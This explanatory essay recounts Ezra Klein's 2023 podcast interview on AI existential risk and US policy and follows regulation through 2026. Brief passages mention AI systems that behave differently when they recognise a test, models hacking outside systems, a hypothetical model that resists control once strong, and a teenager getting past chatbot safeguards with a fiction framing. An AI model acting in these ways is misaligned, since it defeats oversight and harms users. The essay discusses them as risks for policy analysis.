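# Ezra Klein on AI Existential Risk and Washington's Options (80,000 Hours Podcast #157)

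## The interview, Klein's columns and Washington in July 2023

80,000 Hours released a 79-minute podcast interview with Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, on 24 July 2023. Rob Wiblin, the organisation's head of research, interviewed him about what the US government could do about existential risk from artificial intelligence. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address the world's most pressing problems. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good. Wiblin said in his introduction that only a fraction of the podcast's listeners had a serious interest in effective altruism itself, but Klein mostly talked to them as if they all belonged to the movement.

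Klein started as a blogger in the mid-2000s, wrote for The American Prospect and The Washington Post, and co-founded the news site Vox in 2014. According to *Ezra Klein at EA Global Reconnect*, he helped start Vox's Future Perfect, a section that covers many of effective altruism's concerns. He left for the Times in January 2021. He is an expert on how Congress works, which he covered while living in Washington for 14 years. On AI he was a well-connected outsider who found the question of what might go wrong "almost unbearably speculative".

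A month before the release, Wiblin (2023) used an online forum post, *What should I ask Ezra Klein about AI policy proposals?*, to ask readers which claims and proposals to raise. In the interview, he went through the regulatory ideas then in circulation and asked Klein which could work and which could pass. They kept to that subject except for a few minutes on parenthood at the end.

Klein argued that nobody would win a political fight by telling Congress that AI must slow down because it may kill everyone. He thought a rule requiring companies to meet some standard before releasing a product could win, and that it would slow them down as a side effect. He also wanted the government to fund a great deal of public AI research, including safety research, and to start gathering experts immediately. He said people who fear a catastrophe should set up in Washington and get to know the handful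 of legislators and staff who will write the law. He expected Congress to do little until something went wrong, and then to adopt whatever proposals were already available. Political scientists call this pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated equilibrium.

The advice depends on the speed of takeoff, AI's move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is very fast, Klein said, policy will lag so far behind that there is almost nothing to do except hope. He thought a more modest pace was more likely, but said he did not trust any of his own views on this. He also doubted that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do) would arrive soon.

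### Three columns from the spring

Klein had worked out much of this in print between February and April 2023. In his February column on AI business models, "The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About", he argued that people were so absorbed in what the technology could do that they had stopped asking who would use it and for what. If a chatbot is funded by advertising, its owner has a reason to make it persuasive, whether or not it is truthful. He returned to this in the 80,000 Hours interview with a more alarming case, in which a trading fund builds a system it does not understand, connects it to market data and a set of tools, and leaves it to make as much money as it can.

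In March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Klein turned to the speed of AI progress. In an audio commentary, The New York Times' *My View on A.I.*, he said he had come to believe that society was in a possibly brief lull before change became far faster than was safe. He ended the accompanying column, "This Changes Everything", with a choice for society between adapting to the technology much faster and making a collective, enforceable decision to slow it down. He warned that even doing both might not be enough. To show that experts shared the fear, he cited a survey of AI researchers whose median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent.

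That number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) replied. Only a random subset saw the question behind Klein's figure, which was about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human failure to control advanced AI. Other respondents got a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5 percent. Klein's figure is the higher of the two, but it should not be, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the subsets may have differed by chance, or that respondents may have shown the common tendency to find a specific story more probable than a vague one.

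The lower figure has been the steadier of the two. When the survey's organisers put the broader question to AI researchers again in 2023, the median of 1,321 answers was still 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher than the median because a minority of respondents were very worried. On a related question in 2022, about the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad" in the long run, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave zero. Klein used the higher of two available medians, from a sample in which worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. A 5 percent chance of extinction would still justify most of what he went on to propose, but "AI researchers think there is a 10 percent chance" is too strong a summary of the evidence.

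The March column left open what an enforceable slowdown would consist of. Klein took that up in April in "The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them". The surprising thing was that many engineers wanted regulation, even if it slowed them down, because competition was forcing every company to move faster than its own staff thought wise. No single company could stop without losing ground to the others. Klein then named five priorities for lawmakers:

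- Interpretability is the ability to explain, from a model's internal workings, why it produces what it does (Klein uses "explainability" for the same thing). Without it, he argued, society hands more and more decisions to algorithms that nobody understands.
- Security means protecting the models from theft, and Klein's reason was that the easiest way for China or a group of hackers to catch up is to steal the work.
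- Evaluations and audits are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and in an audit someone other than the developer does the testing. Klein wanted them because the companies' own testing was voluntary and inconsistent, so the public had no grounds for confidence in it.
- Liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm that its product causes. Klein thought that companies which had to bear some of the cost would take more care before a release.
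- "Humanness" was his word for how far an AI system imitates a person. He pointed out that this is a design choice, and he worried about systems that win people's affection and then use it to steer what they do.

By July, Klein had grown warier of audits, one of the five items on his April list. After talking to some auditors, he told Wiblin that he was far from convinced anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. He also worried about "audit-washing", where passing a weak audit makes an unsafe model look safe. The April list doesn't include licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a very capable model. Klein said in the interview that he had gone back and forth on licensing.

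### Washington that summer

Klein called Chuck Schumer's speech of 21 June 2023 the most important statement on AI in American politics at that point. Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He used the speech to present his SAFE Innovation Framework (transcript, CSIS 2023), whose letters stand for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered hostile states and criminals who might misuse AI, and workers who might lose their jobs to it. Accountability covered the tracking of children, racial bias in hiring and the use of artists' work without payment, and foundations covered the threat to elections. Schumer described explainability as perhaps the greatest challenge of the four.

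Schumer put innovation above all of these, calling it his "North Star". Klein inferred that Schumer was more afraid of hampering the industry than of leaving it unsafe, though he said this might be unfair. The speech partly supports this reading. Schumer repeatedly said that innovation came first, and he defended guardrails partly by arguing that without them a frightened public would halt innovation. But he also said that the dangers could be extreme, and he included "doom-day scenarios" among the nine or ten subjects he listed for Congress to study, along with copyright, privacy and the workforce.

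Klein was encouraged that Schumer had kept explainability in the framework after experts warned him it might be impossible. But the two men wanted somewhat different things. Schumer wanted companies to tell users, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from. He said the average person didn't need to know the inner workings of the algorithms, and that forcing companies to reveal them would harm innovation. A company could perhaps meet Schumer's requirement with citations and a plausible explanation in plain English. Interpretability in Klein's sense is much harder, because the explanation has to accurately describe what happens inside the model.

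In the speech, Schumer announced a series of "AI insight forums" for the autumn, where senators would meet with developers, executives, scientists, workers and advocates, but he did not present a bill. He thought ordinary hearings, where each member gets five minutes of questions, were too slow for a technology that changed so fast. When asked how long legislation would take, he said months, not weeks or years. The forums ended in a policy roadmap and no comprehensive law.

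In the executive branch, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as the law firm Hunton notes in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023). Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had since left the administration, had led the work. The Blueprint sets out nonbinding principles for automated systems, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and a right to know when such a system is in use and why it reached its result. It mostly addresses the concerns of people already living with these systems, such as job applicants and borrowers, and does not address extinction.

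Klein complained that policymakers in this period relied to a "weird" degree on the people building the systems. He said that when President Biden needed to talk to someone about AI, Biden talked to Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A meeting on 4 May 2023 fits this description. The White House (2023) lists ten officials, led by Vice President Kamala Harris, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, but no independent researcher. However, the meeting was called to remind companies of their duties, so it was natural for their chief executives to attend, and the White House described it as part of a broader effort that also included civil rights organisations and academics. Schumer said he had consulted more than 100 groups before his speech. Klein was reporting an impression from his own conversations. The public record shows that the companies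 had very good access, but is less clear on whether others lacked it.

Klein praised the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), which had received money from people in effective altruism, as an example of how policy work in Washington can be effective. He said that Schumer had chosen CSET as the place to launch his framework. Wiblin added a correction to the recording, explaining that Schumer gave the speech at CSIS, a different think tank with a similar name. Klein also said that Schumer was clearly in touch with CSET, which may well be true, but his evidence for this was the mistaken venue.

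### Why the worried did not agree with each other

Wiblin opened with a listener's question about why people who worry about AI's present harms are at odds with those who worry about its future ones. The listener wrote that people who worry about different harms from the same source are usually allies. Klein distinguished an AI ethics community, concerned with present harms such as bias and disinformation, from an AI risk community, concerned with catastrophe from future AI. He disagreed that the two were looking at the same source of harm, because "they're arguing about what kind of thing we are facing".

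Klein said that many in the AI ethics community regard talk of superintelligence as hype. They think it draws money to a few companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, and distracts from systems that already treat people unfairly. Some add that the money may hasten what the AI risk community fears. To the risk community, algorithmic bias is a real problem, but a small one if the alternative is that everybody dies. Klein also mentioned cultural friction, and remarked that the bitterest political divisions are often between people whose positions are close.

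If he is right, the two groups cannot settle their quarrel by splitting the budget, as they might if they disagreed only about urgency. One group thinks the other's central claim is false and that repeating it does harm. The same difference also determines how a proposal sounds in Congress. Tight government control over who may build the largest models is common sense to someone who thinks of AI as the most dangerous weapon ever made. Klein expected it to look quite unreasonable to a legislator who sees AI as lucrative software that many firms should be free to develop.

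People who disagree about what AI is can still want the same clause in a bill. In his April column, Klein wanted audits to check models for bias and for a tendency to copy themselves across the internet, and one testing body could do both. He predicted that the two communities would find more common ground once a crisis had set Congress to work, because drafting a law, unlike public debate, forces people towards an outcome. He thought he could already see them moving closer in private conversation, if not on Twitter. He also thought both had neglected the subject of his February column, how companies would make money from AI and what the race for that money would do to the technology. He attributed effective altruists' neglect of it to discomfort with criticising capitalism and wealthy people. Wiblin objected that many in the movement already said, more or less, that competition between companies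 could destroy the world. Klein granted that they had noticed the race "all of a sudden", but he maintained the rest of his criticism.

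## How to get a hearing before Congress acts

Klein expected AI law to begin with an accident. He told 80,000 Hours that public attention had drifted since GPT-4's release, and he supposed that another impressive model would bring some of it back. At some point, a system would go wrong in a fairly banal way. Someone would die, a piece of critical infrastructure would go down, or a huge scam would take many people's money or passwords. Members of Congress, already nervous, would start to legislate, and they would have to use whatever ideas were available.

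Wiblin suggested that worried people should therefore keep some ambitious proposals in reserve. Klein wanted the proposals to be accessible to other people. He added that legislators would take an idea only from a source they had reason to trust, and that they needed some relationship with that source before the crisis.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Klein attributed this model to political science. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium in the early 1990s from case studies of US policy. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write that a government can attend to only a few issues at once, so it leaves most of them to small communities of specialists. Sometimes a single interest dominates such a community, an arrangement they call a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on an institution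 that controls the decisions and on a simple, attractive image of the policy.

While people associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise, outsiders mostly left it alone. Opponents then raised images of danger and environmental damage, and the monopoly over nuclear policy began to collapse. When a monopoly is collapsing, newcomers feel entitled to a say, each change makes the next one easier, and policy can move a long way in a few years. Federal crime policy also changed quickly in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together during a period of urban riots. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

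So Klein had the pattern right but was loose about its cause. Baumgartner and colleagues say that a punctuation can follow one major event or minor events that add up over a long period. Cairney (2011) warns against equating punctuations with single events in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*. Klein's picture of a crisis that meets a ready-made proposal is closer to the political scientist John Kingdon's work. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes Kingdon's view that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and that a policy gets its chance in the brief "policy windows" when they meet. The economist Milton Friedman said much the same in a 1982 preface, quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), where he wrote that when a crisis comes, what people do depends "on the ideas that are lying around".

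If only an accident can move Congress, advocates can do little but prepare and wait. In Baumgartner and Jones's account, they can also try to change the image of an issue or take it to a different venue. States, for example, sometimes act on a problem that has not reached the national agenda. An accident may also fail to create an opening for legislation. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a disaster depends partly on whether its cause is clear and whether organised groups are ready to press for action. That finding supports Klein's advice to prepare.

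Klein expected the political response to an AI disaster to depend on its severity, and he thought it reasonable for the solution to be in proportion to the problem. Wiblin asked whether licensing of the largest models might become politically possible after someone used AI to kill a million people. Klein said yes, but if people died a couple at a time, he answered, "look at US gun control laws". If an AI failure left Houston without electricity for three days, he expected Congress to respond with safeguards and testing for AI in critical infrastructure, but not to nationalise the industry. He could imagine far stronger measures only after something like an engineered pathogen, printed by a careless laboratory on an AI user's instructions, even if the authorities stopped the plot at the last minute.

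### What to put on the shelf, and who reads it

Klein's first advice was to write detailed proposals, publish them and let critics attack them. He thought AI regulation was very unlikely to come out of a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. But he had seen good ideas from such posts turn up in the white papers then circulating in Washington, and he wanted many more of them. He argued that a think tank report can be worthwhile even if nobody attends the launch and almost nobody reads it, because perhaps five of its seven readers are congressional staff who have to work on the issue.

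Research on policy entrepreneurs, the people who push an idea until a government adopts it, mostly supports Klein's view. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) argues that by the time people pay attention to a problem, it is too late to produce a solution, so successful entrepreneurs produce the solution first and then look for problems. In the US federal government, they also have to "soften up" their audience over a long period. Cairney also warns, though Klein does not, that scientists tend to put policymakers off with too much evidence, when a good story would make them ask for it.

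Klein's example of an obscure book with a large effect was *Jump-Starting America*, by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson. He said it had been quite important, "as I understand it," to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking and authorised more money for science. Gruber and Johnson proposed that the federal government spend $100 billion a year on developing and commercialising new technology in cities with unused potential, according to Mayor's *To truly 'build back better,' invest in R&D, researchers say*. The Endless Frontier Act, an earlier bill that fed into the 2022 law, similarly offered $100 billion for research and $10 billion for regional technology hubs, according to Senate Democrats' announcement of its reintroduction. Klein's hedge is about the right level of confidence, because competition with China was a large part of the case for that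 bill, and similar proposals don't show that one book shaped the law.

Klein's second instruction was to find out who matters. On any given subject, he said, "it's like seven people end up mattering", because the other members of Congress follow them. An advocate should identify those seven and find out whom they listen to. A key policy may exist only because the person in charge of a subcommittee has known a particular analyst for years. Klein was struck by how little of this his friends in the AI risk community had done. They told him that humanity might die out, but they had not read Schumer's speech and did not know who Ted Lieu, a California congressman interested in AI, was.

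He also wanted them to open offices in Washington, and he argued that small ones would be enough. He considered the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which works on the social safety net, one of the most effective nonprofits anywhere, and he guessed that it had no more than 200 staff. His other example was a cryptocurrency group run by Jerry Brito, with perhaps six or a dozen people. When a big fight over crypto broke out in Congress, the group suddenly mattered because its staff were already in Washington and had spent years getting to know everyone.

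The crypto example is weaker than it sounds. Klein probably meant the 2021 dispute over tax reporting rules in the infrastructure bill, and the industry lost that round in the Senate. It did gain unexpected allies, including Ron Wyden, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, as Financial Advisor reported at the time. A small office with good relationships can get a hearing, but Brito's group also had an industry behind it. The number of crypto lobbyists rose from 115 in 2018 to 320 in 2021, according to Public Citizen's *Capitol Coin*.

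### "You're not that afraid"

Klein's sharpest criticism was about where people who fear AI choose to work. Many he knew worked at AI companies, building the systems that terrified them in a race they admitted they could not stop. Far fewer had gone to Washington to argue for restraint. If you are scared enough to devote your life to the problem but not to live in Washington, he said, "you're not that afraid". He attributed the choice to the social appeal of San Francisco, which is exciting and full of people absorbed in AI who like each other's company. Someone who worries about AI in Washington, he said, is cut off from all that.

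Wiblin offered two defences. If takeoff is fast, decisions inside the companies may be the only ones that come in time, so it helps to have worried people working there. He also thought that most of the community had been too pessimistic about government and had expected no serious political interest, which he called a massive blunder. Klein doubted that anyone could have failed to foresee that powerful systems would attract regulatory interest. On the first point, he replied that the companies were losing their freedom to choose because investors and parent companies now drove many of their decisions. He did not think Sam Altman would keep his job for long if he announced that OpenAI had gone too far. Whatever influence safety-minded staff once had was moving to Washington, Brussels and some state capitals.

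The fast-takeoff defence seems to me the better of Wiblin's two, but people use it to justify too many jobs. It applies to people who can affect whether a company stops or how it secures a model, but does little to justify an engineer's work on making the next model more capable.

They also disagreed about how much of the argument over extinction risk had been won. Wiblin had tweeted that people worried about extinction had "won" and no longer needed to talk to the deniers, and the economist Tyler Cowen had replied that they hadn't. Wiblin explained that he meant enough people were now concerned that advocates should write concrete proposals instead of trying to raise support from 50 to 100 percent. Klein leaned towards Cowen, having covered many issues, including climate change and immigration, that got enormous attention while nothing happened year after year. He thought a special committee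 working quietly would be more likely to produce strong legislation than a loud public quarrel.

That last remark does not fit well with the theory he had cited. Baumgartner and Jones found that quiet specialist communities usually produce small adjustments, and that major change requires high-level attention. They agree with Klein that attention does not guarantee change, since opponents often weaken a reform once the decisions begin.

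Part of the gap Klein complained of has since closed. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had started shortly before the interview, places technology experts as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Center for AI Safety set up a lobbying arm, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, later started Public First, a network of political funds that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

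In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Critics told Politico that the network emphasised extinction over present harms, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect leading companies with ties to the foundation. David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI, later spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". The funding does not show that the fellows' advice was wrong, and the offices that host them choose whom to take. But Klein had said that being heard depends on trust, and relying on one dominant donor makes that trust easier for opponents to attack.

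The companies also began trying to influence Washington, with far more money. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* describes Leading the Future as a $100 million industry-backed fund. It is a super PAC, which may spend without limit on politics as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), Klein named donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, said the fund wanted to beat him badly enough to scare other politicians away from regulating AI. Meanwhile Anthropic, one of the companies Klein had told people to leave, was funding the side that favours regulation, the kind of politics he had told them to take up. His 2023 advice is about reports and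 relationships and hardly mentions campaign money, but by 2026 he was warning that enough of it could subordinate the democratic process to the companies.

### What has moved governments since 2023

Schumer's forums were the first test of Klein's advice. He had urged the AI risk community to get its best spokespeople into them, and some got in. Schumer held nine forums between September and December 2023. The guests at one, on "doomsday scenarios", included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups worried about human extinction from AI. In a roadmap published in May 2024, Schumer and three other senators called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the regulation to committees. Klein's model predicts this kind of result when nothing has gone visibly wrong.

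Two teenagers then died by suicide, a 14-year-old in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and a 16-year-old in California in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Their parents sued. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt a protocol for suicidal users and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Klein's comparison with gun control was too pessimistic here, since a few deaths were enough to get a law passed. But his point about proportion held up, because the law deals with children and suicide and does nothing about more powerful systems.

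Two other state laws fit his model less well, because no catastrophe preceded them. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties. SB 53 followed a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended transparency. Several companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. A good idea was available, a legislator wanted it, and a state was willing to act while Congress was not. Baumgartner and Jones describe that route, and Klein's mention of state capitals allows for it. Without a disaster, however, the two states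 got disclosure rules but no power to license models.

Then in spring 2026 the Trump administration changed its tone. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, what changed officials' minds was Mythos, an Anthropic model good enough at finding ways to break into software that the government saw a risk to national security. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and officials discussed having the government review new models before release. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but much of the account rests on reporting by The New York Times.)

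Officials took an idea off the shelf, as Klein had said they would, but it didn't take an accident to prompt them. They were reacting to what a model could do, and they had mocked the same idea when it came from Biden's people. One of Klein's worries also came true. He had told Wiblin that national security officials, once alarmed, might want to control the most powerful AI themselves instead of making everyone safer. While the White House was resisting wider access for companies, other officials were working to spread Mythos through the government, and the National Security Agency was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

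The elections of November 2026 added another kind of pressure. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and anger over data centres helped to shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). AI and crypto super PACs together spent $250 million, but their candidates lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The super PACs had put $74.7 million into the losing campaigns and $28.3 million into the winning ones. Those figures combine two industries, and many of the Republicans they backed would have lost anyway in a bad year for their party. The results are better evidence that money could not save a candidate than that voters punished anyone for taking it.

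Data centres are an economic and local grievance, so it would also be a mistake to read the result as a vote about extinction. Signé cites a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced policymakers when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics. Data centres gave AI a worse image without any single disaster, which is closer to Baumgartner and Jones's account than to Klein's.

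Ted Lieu, whom Klein's friends had never heard of, was by then vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. After the election he promised to call AI companies in for hearings and to insist on "reasonable guardrails". Another House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause on advanced AI, and Wiener won a seat in the House. The libertarian magazine Reason, which reported all this with dismay, feared that "guardrails" would come to mean officials deciding who may build software. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected the best opening to come right after the midterms and to close with the next primaries. If he is right, an advocate who waited until November to look for the seven people would be starting late.

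### A danger that gives no warning

The main objection to waiting for a crisis is that the danger people fear most may not produce one in time to help. Klein partly conceded this. Contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power everyone saw at Hiroshima, he said that one of the most worrying things about the area is that "it doesn't look that bad until it's too late". He had also set aside the case in which AI kills everyone suddenly, because his scenario would then be irrelevant. His account is a fair description of how Congress works, but as a plan for preventing extinction it leaves out the most important case.

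Slower progress does not fully solve the problem, because an accident can serve as a warning only if it is small enough to survive and resembles the larger danger. If Klein is right that laws match the accidents that prompt them, a series of suicides and scams will lead to rules about those harms. An AI system that behaves well while it is weak and resists control only once it is strong might give legislators nothing to react to until it is too late to do much.

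The Mythos episode is the best evidence against this objection, because officials acted before a disaster. But skill at breaking into software is unusually easy to demonstrate, because the National Security Agency can test a model on a Microsoft product and see what flaws it finds. Nobody has an equally simple way to show a sceptical senator that a well-behaved model would act against its owners if it could.

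## Which demands to make of AI companies

When Wiblin asked for the best way to slow AI, Klein said he would do it by "forcing it to be better". He thought a call for a pause would lose, but that a politician could win by insisting that a company meet some standard before releasing a product. Governments routinely demand this of other industries. Klein gave the example of nuclear power, where nobody in the United States may cut every corner to build a plant as fast as possible.

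He also said that Americans more or less can't build nuclear plants. That makes the example more appealing to people who want AI stopped than to anyone trying to reassure the industry, because a rule about quality can become almost a ban.

### A standard that no system could meet

Klein applied his rule to a very hard case. He thought it was possible to win a political fight for a level of interpretability that would make the major AI systems of 2023 "null and void". He admitted that the companies did not know how to reach that level and that perhaps nobody ever would.

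Such a standard would be a pause until someone could meet it, and a harsher one than most people were asking for. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Klein's standard would have applied to products already on sale, and it had no end date.

A six-month pause ends after six months, whether or not anyone has learned anything, whereas a standard lasts until somebody meets it, so every company has a commercial reason to pay for the research. Wiblin liked interpretability rules partly for this reason. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later made a related complaint about the 2023 pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that its supporters could not say what they would do with the extra time, because studying the models of that period for alignment problems was like studying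 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Klein's rule would at least make clear that the time was for interpretability research.

A standard can also be narrower than a pause. Klein suggested that Congress might demand interpretability "particularly for AI that does X", and American law already has something like this for loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from doing so. A lender that cannot explain its model has to use a simpler one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to explain how their models reach an answer.

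Researchers can now explain some of what happens inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how one of Anthropic's models added two two-digit numbers. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That answer was false, though it might have satisfied Schumer, who wanted simple explanations for users. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical uses of the tools.

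A law that required a full and accurate account of a model's workings would still rule out every major system. A regulator could now make the more modest demand that developers use their existing tools to look for particular problems. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with the model recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved worse.

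Klein's claim that the strong version could win is harder to believe. The companies would immediately tell legislators that this requirement would shut down products their constituents use every day. The easiest compromise would be to keep the word "explainability" in the bill but settle for Schumer's weaker version.

### Who pays when a model does harm

Klein thought liability deserved more attention. He asked whether someone who buys access to an OpenAI model and does something terrible with it is solely at fault, given how little control they have over the model. He thought it would be crazy to hold developers liable for everything anyone does with their models. But if the law put much of the responsibility on the people who design the models, they would have to be very sure of their work before releasing it.

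Klein used a microwave to explain where a company's liability should end. If he hits someone with his microwave, the manufacturer owes nothing. If it explodes because it was badly made, the manufacturer pays. The manufacturer also has to make sure it doesn't explode when his four-year-old pounds on all the buttons at once, because a sensible company would expect that. Laws of this kind depend on words like "reasonably" and "predictable", which courts interpret case by case, and Klein was happy to leave that to them. He expected companies to respond by testing their models so thoroughly that the records would impress a judge.

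Klein thought holding AI companies liable seems strange to people only because of social media. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the public came to assume that digital companies are not responsible for much. But a chatbot writes its own answers, and Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, has said that it does not cover those answers.

The hard case is a jailbreak, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its safeguards. Companies know this happens. Klein said that releasing the models of 2023 would have been negligent if they had been good enough to give real help with a biological weapon, and the "saving grace" was that they were not. He imagined a lawsuit uncovering emails in which OpenAI's staff warned that a model was still easy to jailbreak and the leadership replied that they had to beat Google to market.

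That saving grace looks much weaker now. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons (Wimbish and Dayen, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, 2026). The imaginary emails also have a real counterpart. According to a New York Times report from the same month, OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company would find it hard to argue in court that it could not have foreseen a disaster it had described to investors.

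The parents of the 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025 have sued OpenAI in a case very close to Klein's example. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release a model before Google did, and that their son got past some of ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his questions as material for a story. OpenAI answered that his death resulted from misuse of the product, and that its terms forbid users to bypass its protections. That defence treats the case like Klein's example of someone hitting himself with a microwave. But it is predictable that teenagers will tell a chatbot that something is for a story, so the case looks more like his example of a child pounding on the buttons.

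California tried to write a duty of care into law with SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or an attack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. An earlier draft had demanded "reasonable assurance", but Wiener softened it after the industry objected. He also gave up most of the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

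Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky. The bill is weak evidence against Klein's view, because opponents attacked it as a brake on innovation even though it would have required companies to meet a standard, not to stop. But it passed both houses of the legislature, and no bill for a pause has come close to doing that.

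Senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from suits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, as long as the developers publish enough about how the models work. Congress had passed neither bill by the end of 2025.

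A family can sue without a new law, as the Californian parents have done. In September 2026, Wimbish and Dayen asked why Democrats in Congress were panicking about AI when they "could just use existing laws".

Liability has a limit that Klein did not discuss. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody can sue after an extinction. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. He would also require developers to carry insurance. This gives companies a reason to avoid near misses, although it still depends on a near miss happening and a victim suing.

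### Whatever earns money fastest

Klein kept returning to a point he thought others neglected, that the kind of AI people end up with will depend on which kinds win customers quickly and look profitable. He already considered it a harm that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, got far less attention than one chatbot after another.

Klein did not think chatbots were a good thing to reward so heavily. He had asked one for a college application essay about a childhood car accident, and it wrote an amazing one in which he took up martial arts, learned to trust his body again and worked in a hospital with other survivors. None of it had happened. He called this bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: speech produced without regard for whether it is true. He feared that a flood of such material, even without deliberate disinformation, would make it harder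 for everyone to find out anything.

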